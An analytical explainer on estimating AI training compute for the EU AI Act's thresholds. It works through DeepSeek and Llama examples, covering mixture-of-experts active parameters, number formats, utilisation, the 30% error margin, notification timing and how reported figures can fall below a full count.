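The European Commission's version of 6ND uses the total number of parameters, which works for the dense models it is meant for because all their parameters are active. For other designs, a provider can use the Commission's more general method, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Erben and colleagues state explicitly that only active parameters count. They apply the same principle to models in which half the parameters are zeros in a fixed pattern, counting only the operations on the other half.

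### What counts as active

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) defines active parameters as those activated per token, which leaves some details open. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists enough dimensions to work out where DeepSeek-V3's parameters are and which of them are used in arithmetic for a given token.

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
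|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Feed-forward networks in the first three layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output step, which predicts the next token | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input embedding table | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

All of the routers' parameters count as active because the routers score every expert for every token, but the input embedding table is left out because looking up a token takes no arithmetic. DeepSeek's published figure of 37 billion apparently leaves the table out too, since including it would give 37.6 billion, which rounds to 38.

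The largest error would come from counting only the routed experts that the router picks, which gives 20.4 billion parameters, 44% too low. Leaving out the routers and the output step changes the count by only 2.8%, which is within the Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance for approximations.

Some designs use more experts for some tokens than for others. The developer then needs the average number used per token over the whole run, which it can take from its training logs.

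### DeepSeek-V3's operation count

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the higher EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. Using the wrong parameter count would therefore lead DeepSeek to notify the Commission of a model well below the threshold.

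The lower figure is still slightly too low, because the formula omits attention. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the training computation at about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. At that rate, pre-training took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The shortcut for dense models estimates the addition for attention as context length divided by 12 times the model's width, which gives under 5% for V3 instead of about 13%. It fails because V3's attention heads together are almost three times as wide as the model.

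Two smaller items are also missing:

- After pre-training, DeepSeek trained the model on longer texts, first of 32,000 tokens and then of 128,000. The batch sizes imply about 126 billion tokens in all, less than 1% of the pre-training total. But attention is so expensive at these lengths that this stage took about 10^23 FLOP.
- During training, V3 has an extra layer that predicts the token after next. The model can run without this layer, so the 37 billion leaves it out. Its predictions still help train the main model, so the European Commission's general rule appears to include it. From the model's dimensions, it adds about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

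The total comes to about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20% more than the simple formula gives.

#### More capability per operation

Llama 3.1 405B took about ten times as many operations to train as DeepSeek-V3, yet V3's base model beat Llama's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Better data and training methods explain part of this, but a mixture-of-experts design also gets more capability out of each operation, because the model can store more without doing more arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be more capable than a dense one before it reaches a compute threshold.

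Counting total parameters would not solve this, because it would count every expert as active on every token. It would multiply the estimate for V3 by 18, but V3 is not 18 times as capable as a dense model trained with the same number of operations. The Commission can still designate a model that falls below the threshold if it deserves scrutiny.

### Two open models from 2026

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much closer to the higher EU threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and that DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. With total parameters, it would give 3.2 × 10^26, which is also above the American thresholds of 10^26.

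The omissions matter in this case because a full count probably puts pre-training alone at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP or more, above the 10^25 threshold. V4 compresses earlier tokens to reduce the computation attention needs, but the dimensions in the report imply that attention still adds at least 6% to the estimate, even for the shortest training texts. The extra prediction layer adds about 4%.

A model can also have more than one active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that activates 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing an answer. Most prompt tokens skip the second half of the layers, because the model does not have to predict anything from them. In training, however, it normally predicts the next token at every position, so 16 billion is almost certainly the right figure for estimating training compute. With 45 trillion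 training tokens, the estimate is 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using 8 billion would halve that estimate.

The same model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables that store information about short sequences of tokens. Reading these tables takes no arithmetic, as with an input embedding table, so the active parameter count should exclude them but include the small matrices that process the retrieved numbers.

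### Number formats and peak speed

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. Shorter formats have fewer bits for each:

| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Possible bit patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 65,536 |
| FP8, as used for DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 256 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 16 |

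With so few values available, software has to rescale numbers to fit the format, usually by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale. DeepSeek used blocks of 128 numbers for the data flowing through V3, and blocks of 16 for the FP4 values that V4.1-Flash stores.

Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multiplication circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip, and memory can deliver more numbers per second. Erben and colleagues note that halving the number of bits generally doubles the peak speed. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16 and about 1,979 trillion in FP8. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speeds in these formats.

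The FP8 peak and the 16-bit peak that is doubled by assuming sparsity are both 1,979 trillion operations per second, so anyone who finds that figure in a table should check which peak it is.

### Why every operation counts equally

The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The Frontier Model Forum and Erben et al. recommend the same. An FP8 multiplication therefore counts as much as a BF16 one, although it takes the chip half as long.

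The main reason is that lower precision has so far reduced capability only slightly. Erben and colleagues say that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. DeepSeek tested FP8 against BF16 by training models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens. The FP8 models' loss, which measures prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result.

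Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls very slowly as compute rises. By their scaling law, a developer could close a 0.25% gap in loss with about 5% more compute. Newer scaling laws give somewhat larger figures, but an FP8 operation still clearly contributes far more than half as much to training as a BF16 one.

Counting operations equally at every precision also removes an easy way to lower the reported total. If each FP8 operation counted as half an operation, a developer could switch to FP8, train nearly the same model and report little more than half the compute.

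An operation's precision would also be hard to define. When DeepSeek trained V3, the chips multiplied 8-bit numbers but added the products in 22-bit registers. After every 128 products, the software moved the running total to 32-bit registers to limit rounding errors. A rule that weighted operations by precision would have to specify which of these three formats to use.

#### The objection

A low-precision operation can still add less capability, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the underlying workload may differ. The evidence for counting operations equally at every precision is good for FP8 but much weaker for FP4, which rounds far more coarsely. If an FP4 operation adds noticeably less capability, equal counting will overstate the compute of models trained in FP4 relative to their capability, which is a safer error for a first filter than understating it.

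Developers often weight operations by precision when they compare running costs. In one chart, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts an FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation and an FP4 operation as a quarter. *DeepSeek-V4* likewise states some of its figures in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs". This is reasonable for comparing costs, but a developer that copies such a figure into a legal estimate will report too little compute. With the chart's weights, V3's 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would shrink to about 2.1 × 10^24.

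### DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours

The number format affects a hardware-based estimate, because the hardware's peak speed depends on the format, but not an architecture-based one, because the number of operations is the same in any format.

DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800-hours to train V3. At full speed, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations in BF16 or 2.0 × 10^25 in FP8. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the formula is therefore 33% of the BF16 peak, or 17% of the FP8 peak. Both percentages describe the same run, and each gives the right answer only with its own peak:

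| Peak speed | Utilisation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 33%, measured against BF16 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| FP8 | 17%, measured against FP8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| FP8 | 33%, measured against BF16 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| BF16 | 17%, measured against FP8 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

This mistake is easy to make with V3. Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 39%, slightly higher than 33% because they include attention and measure only pre-training. They calculated it against the BF16 peak, although most of the arithmetic was in FP8. A reader who knows that V3 trained in FP8 might apply the 39% to the FP8 peak and get 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the right answer.

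Someone without a measured utilisation figure could make a larger error. Combining the 50% utilisation from the European Commission's worked examples with the FP8 peak gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, about three times the formula's figure and just below the threshold.

The error grows for formats with fewer bits. If a chip is four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, confusing the two peaks throws the estimate off by a factor of four in either direction. Utilisation above 100% is a sure sign of a mismatch. For example, a run at 30% of that chip's FP4 peak is at 120% of its BF16 peak.

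#### Mixed precision

Almost all large models are trained in more than one number format. DeepSeek used FP8 for the large matrix multiplications in V3's layers, in both the forward and backward passes. It kept attention, the routers, normalisation and the output step in BF16 or 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors do more damage there. About 85% of the operations were in FP8, as estimated from the model's dimensions.

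A developer could calculate a blended peak for this mixture by adding up the time each share of the operations would take at its own peak speed, then dividing the total operations by that time. For V3 this gives about 1,720 trillion operations per second. Averaging the two speeds in proportion to the operations gives 1,830 trillion, which is too high because the chip spends more time on each BF16 operation.

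The developer can more easily choose one format's peak for the whole run and measure utilisation against it. The choice of format then cancels out of the compute estimate, as in the first two rows of the table. If the format changes between stages, the developer can choose a peak for each stage and measure that stage's utilisation against it. In either case, the documentation should name the format next to the utilisation figure.

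### FP4 in recent models

"FP4" in a model's description often refers to how the model stores numbers, not how it multiplies them. DeepSeek-V4 stores the parameters of its routed experts in FP4. During post-training, DeepSeek used quantisation-aware training, which rounds these parameters to four bits so that the model learns to tolerate the lost precision. The chips then multiply the rounded parameters by FP8 numbers, and *DeepSeek-V4* notes that on existing hardware this has the same peak speed as multiplying FP8 numbers by each other. A compute estimate for this stage would therefore use the FP8 peak, not the FP4 peak.

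V4.1-Flash also stores information about earlier tokens in FP4. But the software converts it back to a longer format before the attention calculation, so this saves memory but not arithmetic.

The same parameters can also run in different formats on different chips. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a smaller V4 model on AMD chips that have no FP4 circuits. The software unpacks the four-bit parameters while the model runs, and the chips calculate in a longer format they support. If a developer generates synthetic data or rollouts on older chips, the relevant peak is the one for the format the chips use to multiply.

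Developers can also use FP4 for the arithmetic of pre-training itself, the subject of *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*. The FP4 peak then applies to the FP4 part of the work, and a utilisation figure from an earlier BF16 run no longer applies.

### One-bit models

In BitNet, a design from 2023, each weight in the main matrices is either 1 or −1, so it needs only one bit, the shortest possible format. Multiplying by such a weight only keeps or flips a number's sign, so a chip built for the purpose could replace most multiplications with additions.

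Erben and colleagues suggest, based on energy use, that this could reduce the training formula from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. In the BitNet paper's figures for a 30-billion-parameter model, a 16-bit multiplication and addition together use 7.66 picojoules, while BitNet's equivalents use 0.20. The ratio is about 38, and 6 divided by 38 is about 0.16.

But an addition that takes a tenth of the energy is still one operation. If energy use determined the count, FP8 operations would also have to count for less than BF16 ones, which Erben and colleagues reject. The suggestion also conflicts with their advice, in the same paragraph, to count the operations actually performed. In the footnote that derives the figure, they call it an estimate for running the model, although 6ND is a formula for training.

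Counting the operations gives a much higher figure. Suppose that changing a sign is free and that the software uses the one-bit weights wherever it can:

- The forward pass takes one addition per parameter per token instead of a multiplication and an addition.
- Tracing the error back through the layer also takes one addition.
- Calculating how to change each weight still takes two operations, because it multiplies two ordinary numbers. Training software normally keeps a more precise copy of every weight and updates that.

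The total is 4ND, a third less than for an ordinary model. Today's chips generally have no circuits for one-bit weights, so the software multiplies by 1 or −1 in a longer format, and the total remains 6ND.

For a one-bit model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, 6ND gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 4ND gives 8 × 10^24. The energy-based formula gives 3.2 × 10^23, about 3% of the higher EU threshold. A provider that relied on it could train a very large model and appear to be far below that threshold.

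### What the word "operation" leaves open

Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The definition sets no minimum precision, so FP8 and FP4 operations count, but it leaves several other questions open.

The literal meaning of "assignment" includes copying a number from one place to another, so every embedding table lookup and every conversion between number formats would count. Nobody counts these operations, and the European Commission's own formulas leave them out.

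Because the definition covers operations "involving" floating-point numbers, it includes adding floating-point values according to a one-bit weight, even though the weight itself is not a floating-point number. If the values are also integers, the operation falls outside the definition, and a developer could then argue that most of the model's forward pass takes no floating-point operations. Formats in which a block of integers shares one scale are harder to classify, because each number is an integer but shares an exponent with the rest of its block.

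The American texts avoid this problem by counting integer operations too. But they don't say whether changing a sign is an operation, or how to count logic instructions. If both the weights and the data are single bits, a chip can compare 64 pairs with one instruction, which could count as one operation or as 64.

None of this makes much difference to models trained in BF16 or FP8, the formats developers have used for the large models with published training details. For models trained in other formats, the Commission could resolve most of the uncertainty by adding a sentence to its annex saying that each addition or multiplication of two numbers counts as one operation, regardless of the numbers' format or how many the chip handles at once.

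## Comparing the two estimates, stating the error and notifying

A developer with complete records can estimate its training compute from the model's design and again from hardware use. The gap between the two results gives a rough idea of how far off either could be. The developer then has to settle on one figure, judge its accuracy and decide whether to notify the Commission.

### How closely the methods agree

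Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough detail for both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. In an earlier, smaller comparison, Epoch AI found that the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7 and concluded that the methods tend to agree within a factor of two.

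Erben and colleagues cite that factor of two as a maximum, but their data seem to contradict it. If the 1.4 is the average ratio of the larger estimate to the smaller, no ratio can be below 1, so the standard deviation can be 0.68 only if at least one model's estimates differed by a factor of more than 2.5.

Both comparisons rely on published information, so the researchers sometimes had to guess an input, usually the utilisation. A developer can measure its own utilisation, so its estimates should be more accurate. Estimates by outsiders are often much less accurate. Even the most reliable label in Epoch AI's database, "Confident", means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three.

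### The proposal to report both

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates. The regulator would then compare the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product, with the threshold. This mean suits estimates that differ by a ratio, because the ratio of the mean to the lower estimate equals the ratio of the higher estimate to the mean. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is 1.18 times the lower estimate.

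The study treats that 18% as the error that remains after averaging, but the figure is only how far the mean is from each estimate. If the architecture-based estimate is exactly right and the hardware-based one is 40% too high, the mean is 18% too high, and the developer would have done better to discard the hardware-based estimate. Averaging also can't correct an error that both estimates share, such as a wrong token count that the developer also used to calculate utilisation.

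The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, without explaining the change. This mean is twice the product of the two estimates divided by their sum, and it is lower than the geometric mean unless the estimates are equal. The gap is only 1.4% when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, but the choice of mean can still determine whether a model crosses a threshold. For estimates of 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is just over the higher EU threshold, while the harmonic mean is below it at 9.5 × 10^24. The annex's recommendation is probably a mistake, since the main text explains why it uses the geometric mean and bases its 20% significance rule on it.

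The European Commission did not adopt the proposal. Providers may choose any method that is accurate enough, and they need only one estimate. Calculating both is still worthwhile, and Epoch AI recommends it as a sanity check. A developer that finds a large gap between the two estimates should look for the cause before averaging them.

### Llama 3.1 405B from its chip-hours

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 reports 39.3 million H100-hours for the family's three models. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the speed that each chip achieved in three configurations, so the calculation needs only hours and speed:

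| Chips | Tokens per text | FLOP per second per chip | Reported MFU | Estimate if all the hours ran at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 trillion | 43% | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 trillion | 41% | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 trillion | 38% | 4.2 × 10^25 |

Meta doesn't say how many hours it spent in each configuration, but any mixture gives a total between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the middle speed, the estimate is 17% above the 3.8 × 10^25 that the simple formula gives and 9% above the 4.07 × 10^25 that includes attention.

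Idle time could explain the rest of the difference. At 400 trillion FLOP per second, 16,384 chips would need 72 days to perform 4.07 × 10^25 operations, but 30.84 million chip-hours is 78 days on the same chips. Restarts, lost work and post-training could easily account for the six extra days. Recomputation does not explain them, because MFU excludes it.

The reported hours are consistent with the reported tokens. The comparison tests little else, because measured MFU and the formula use the same count of operations per token. The geometric mean of the simple count and the middle estimate is 4.1 × 10^25. Every figure is about four times the higher EU threshold, so the choice of method has no legal effect.

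### Model H

The two methods disagree badly on Model H, one of the eight models that the European Commission used to justify the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines describe it only as a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours of training on H100s. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The guidelines print this as 6.5 × 10^23. That is the highest figure among the eight models, although Model H is one of the smallest.

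Model H is almost certainly Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. NVIDIA's published copy of the model card lists 460,000 hours for the 3-billion-parameter version and 830,000 for the two together, which leaves exactly 370,000 for the smaller one. The listed 700 watts per chip also fits an H100.

Meta gives the model's exact size as 1.23 billion parameters and its training data as up to 9 trillion tokens. The standard formula then gives:

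6 × 1.23 billion × 9 trillion = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the threshold. To reach 6.5 × 10^23, Meta would have had to train the model on about 88 trillion tokens. If the formula is right and all the hours went into training, the chips achieved only 5% of their peak speed.

#### Distillation

Meta trained the model partly by distillation. According to another copy of the card from NVIDIA, Meta used logits (the raw scores from which soft labels are calculated) from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. If both of these teacher models had processed all 9 trillion tokens, their forward passes would have taken 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the Commission's figure.

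The teachers can't have done that much computation. The card lists 86,000 hours for generating logits for both small models. In that time, H100s at full 16-bit speed could perform at most 3.1 × 10^23 operations, enough for the two teachers to process about 2 trillion tokens. The card lists these hours separately from the 370,000, so the teachers' computation does not explain the gap. Loading the teachers' logits could have slowed the small model's training, but Meta has published nothing that shows by how much.

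#### The assumed utilisation

The 50% utilization figure is a more likely cause of the discrepancy. The European Commission carried it over from Model B, an image generator trained on an older type of chip. Small language models often achieve far lower utilization on large clusters. For example, the 1.7-billion-parameter Turkish legal model reached about 20% on 400 H100s. At 20%, Model H's hours give 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

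The formula also gives too low a count because it leaves out attention, which accounts for a larger share of the compute in small models. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. If it was trained on the same mixture of short and long texts as Llama 3.1 405B, including attention would raise the count to about 9.2 × 10^22 operations.

The two corrections reduce the gap between the estimates from a factor of ten to a factor of three. Some of the remaining hours may have gone to restarts, post-training or idle time, but the card does not break them down. Averaging the original estimates would only hide the gap. Their geometric mean is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP and their harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, both above the threshold.

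#### What this means for the threshold

The lower figure would not undermine the Commission's choice of 10^23, because five of the other seven models exceed that threshold on the standard formula, which needs no assumption about utilisation.

Llama 3.2 1B may also be over the threshold for a different reason. Meta made it by pruning (removing parts of) a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Under the guidelines' rule on a provider's own modifications, the small model would legally be a version of the larger one. Training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which happens to be close to the figure the Commission calculated from the small model's hours.

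### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within an overall margin of "30% of the reported estimate", meaning that the true value is between 0.7 and 1.3 times the reported figure. If a provider reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP. A model can therefore be well over the higher threshold even though its provider's estimate is below it and within the accepted margin.

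Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, it allows more overstatement than understatement relative to the true value. The lowest acceptable report is the true value divided by 1.3, which is 23% too low, and the highest is the true value divided by 0.7, which is 43% too high. If the margin had been 30% of the true value, a report of 9.9 × 10^24 would have been acceptable for a true total as high as 1.41 × 10^25.

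Because of this unevenness, the average disagreement between the methods, a factor of 1.4, is within the margin if the higher estimate is reported and the lower one is correct. If the lower estimate is reported and the higher one is correct, the error is 40% of the reported value, which is too large. The Commission's figure for Model H would meet the standard only if the chips had achieved at least 35% utilisation.

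If the reported total is 7.7 × 10^24 or less, the model is below the higher threshold even if the provider has understated the compute by the full margin. If the total is above 1.43 × 10^25, the model is over the threshold even if the provider has overestimated by the full margin. Between those figures, the reported total alone isn't enough to tell whether the model is over the threshold.

#### Combining the errors of several stages

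The margin applies to the whole estimate. A provider can't allow itself 30% on the parameter count and another 30% on the token count, because together they could make the total 69% higher than reported. But a large uncertainty in a small stage does little harm. Suppose a provider plans the following:

- pre-training with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 5%
- synthetic data generation with 0.6 × 10^24, give or take 50%
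- reinforcement learning with 0.9 × 10^24, give or take 50%

The total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If all three errors went in the same direction, they would add up to 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, or 12% of the total. That error is well within the margin, but the upper end of the estimate, 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the threshold.

#### Whether a provider may choose the low end

The guidelines explain that the margin exists because precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training is complete. It allows for honest error and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider that believes its total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP cannot report 9.5 × 10^24 on the grounds that the two figures are within 30% of each other. It knows that its model will cross the threshold, and the Act's duty to notify depends on that knowledge.

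The provider's obligation is less clear when two reasonable methods give estimates on opposite sides of the threshold. A provider might get 9.5 × 10^24 from one and 1.15 × 10^25 from the other, with no strong reason to prefer either. Read literally, the guidelines allow it to use the lower estimate, because "best judgement" describes how accurate the provider thinks the estimate is and does not require the best available method. But the guidelines also say that a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. A provider with one credible estimate above the threshold would have trouble arguing that it could not foresee this. The safer course is to notify and explain the disagreement.

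The margin also does not excuse a known omission. If a provider knowingly leaves out rollouts that the counting rule includes, its total might still be within 30% of the true value, but the provider could have corrected the error, which did not come from honest uncertainty.

### From forecast to notification

The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or the provider learns that it will. The provider usually learns this long before the model meets the requirement, so in practice the two-week period starts with the forecast.

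Erben and colleagues looked at how early a developer could know how much compute a training run will use. The developer plans its infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, when the total is still very uncertain, and settles the model's design in the last three months. Small trial runs in the last two to six weeks make the forecast more reliable. The developer then commits its chips and fixes the configuration. Erben and colleagues consider this the best time to notify, because the forecast is good and the main run has not begun. Their main text puts this step at most two weeks before training, but their summary suggests three to four weeks.

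The European Commission does not tie the duty to a particular stage. A provider that decides six months in advance to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP already knows that it will cross the threshold. A provider whose forecast is below the threshold must monitor expected as well as actual compute. The planned model with a total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could develop like this:

| Time | What happens | Estimated total | What the provider should do |
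|---|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | The provider fixes its plan | 9.5 × 10^24 | Record the estimate and monitor |
| Month 3 | Pre-training ends, having taken 8.2 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Update the estimate |
| Month 4 | The provider doubles the budget for reinforcement learning to 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | Notify within two weeks |
| Month 6 | Reinforcement learning ends, having taken 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 | Update the documentation |

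When the provider doubles the budget in month 4, the model has used only 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The two weeks to notify start with that decision, so a provider that waited for its logs to pass 10^25 would probably notify too late. If the provider later stopped reinforcement learning after 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 and the model would not cross the threshold. The guidelines have no specific procedure for withdrawing a notification in that case.

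Some developers may eventually update one model continuously, with no main run to plan for. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers notify when they commit to a training programme that they expect to cross the threshold within a set period. If a company continues training another developer's model, it should notify once it is reasonably certain that the original and additional compute will together exceed the threshold.

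### What to submit and what to keep

The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The provider should compare the unrounded figure with the threshold, because 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP rounds to exactly 10^25 and the presumption applies only above that. According to the European Commission's web page on the guidelines, providers must submit notifications through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents.

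Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty of the estimate. These records matter most for a provider that stays just below the threshold and never notifies, since they may be the only evidence that it estimated in good faith.

The AI Act requires the technical documentation for general-purpose models to cover the model's design, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, as well as the compute figure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns these requirements into a Model Documentation Form, where providers report the training time, the compute and energy used, and the methods used to obtain the compute and energy figures.

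Erben and colleagues recommend more detailed records:

- the number and type of chips in each stage
- the measured utilisation and the number format
- the model's total and active parameters
- the shortest and longest training times that the developer expects
- the method of estimation and its assumptions

They point to the infrastructure and training sections of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* as an example of suitable documentation, although these lack a training timeline and full details of the dataset. The card for Llama 3.2 1B gives chip-hours and an upper limit on tokens but no utilisation, so it supports estimates of both 6.6 × 10^22 and 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A provider can prevent this ambiguity by recording tokens, chip-hours and utilisation separately for each stage, and by stating whether the hours include idle time and failed runs.

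## How far a reported figure can fall below a full count

Two developers could train the same model and keep the same records, yet one could report several times as much compute as the other because it counts work that the other leaves out. Whether the lower figure is acceptable depends on how the developer arrived at it.

### Four ways to arrive at a low figure

A figure can be too low because of an honest error, such as a token count that misses repeated data. In that case, the developer believes the figure and would correct it after finding the mistake.

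A reported figure may also fall below a full count because the developer made a choice that the rules permit. For example, the European Commission lets providers leave out recomputation, so a total without it is correct under that rule even though the chips performed more operations.

A developer can also arrange the training so that the rule counts less of it, for instance by taking training data from a strong model whose own training is exempt. The reported total is then accurate under the rule, but it is a worse guide to what the model can do. Casper and colleagues expect loose rules to encourage this "creative compliance", a term from research on financial reporting.

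The last possibility is false reporting, where the developer enters numbers it knows are wrong or leaves out work it knows the rule includes. An honest error can produce the same figure, so false reporting differs only in what the developer knew. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones.

### One model, counted in full

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 5 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains it on half of them. The developer also has an unreleased teacher model with 300 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher generated 2 trillion tokens of private text for the smaller model's training data.

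| Work | FLOP | Running total | Under the Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | Counts |
| Attention over long texts | 0.5 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 | Counts |
| Generating rollouts | 1.0 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^24 | Counts |
| Training on rollouts | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 | Counts |
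| Recomputation | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.38 × 10^25 | Optional |
| Experiments | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.38 × 10^25 | Optional |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 | 5.98 × 10^25 | Optional |

The correct total under the European Commission's rule is 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify the Commission. The whole project took about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the figure Casper and colleagues would have the developer report. A developer that follows the Commission's rule exactly in this case therefore leaves out about 81% of the project's computation.

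The full figure depends on how the developer divides the teacher model's training compute among the models that used it. If it divided that compute equally among ten models, this model's total would be 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The allowance for experiments is modest, since it less than doubles the Commission's total, while spending at large developers suggests a ratio of three to six.

Three lower figures are possible without changing anything about the training:

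| What the developer reports | FLOP | Shortfall from 1.14 × 10^25 | Acceptable to the Commission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except synthetic data | 1.02 × 10^25 | 11% | No, unless the data is public |
| The lowest figure whose 30% margin still reaches the truth | 8.8 × 10^24 | 23% | Only as an honest best judgement |
| Pre-training alone | 7.2 × 10^24 | 37% | No |

Leaving out the synthetic data leaves the model above the threshold, so the developer would still have to notify but would report too low a figure. The other two figures are below the threshold. A developer cannot deliberately leave out the synthetic data and then apply the margin to the rest, which would give 7.8 × 10^24.

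The attention, rollouts and synthetic data come to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7% of the whole project, but the model is over the threshold only if they are counted. The Commission allows exclusions more than eleven times as large, provided that no weights or data from the experiments went into the model.

### How far honest error can go

An engineer could get a figure below the threshold for this model just by applying 6ND. The model trains on 14.5 trillion tokens, including rollouts, and the formula gives 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula leaves out attention and the computation used to generate text, so this figure is 24% too low, just outside the Commission's margin.

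If the engineer remembers to add the synthetic data, the estimate rises to 9.9 × 10^24. This is 13% too low, well within the margin the Commission accepts in an honest estimate, but it is still below the threshold, while the full count is above it. The provider would therefore not notify. Once it discovered the mistake, it would have two weeks to notify.

Honest errors can also make an estimate too high, especially one based on hardware use. These may not cancel out the errors that make estimates too low, because developers have more reason to look for mistakes that raise their figure. A provider whose first estimate is 1.14 × 10^25 will probably check every input, because exceeding the threshold brings compliance costs, while one whose first estimate is 9.9 × 10^24 may file it without further checks. If many developers do this, reported figures near the threshold will tend to be low even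 without deliberate understatement.

False inputs have no such limit, because a developer can choose them to produce any total it wants. One that trained on 12 trillion tokens but reported 9 trillion would get a total of 9.6 × 10^24. The developer is constrained by the risk that the false number will conflict with chip-hours, energy use or the model's performance.

### Arranging the training so that less counts

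#### Distilling from an unreleased model

Now suppose the teacher's text is good enough for the developer to get an equally capable model from 9 trillion tokens instead of 12. Pre-training takes 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the total is 9.6 × 10^24, the same as in the false report, but now every input is true. The model is below the threshold, and the count excludes the teacher's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer may have no duties under the Act for the teacher model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the developer never sells the teacher. But Recital 97 exempts internal use only if it is "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties". The Commission could argue that a teacher is essential to a product that would not exist without it, although the guidelines do not make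 that argument when they discuss distillation.

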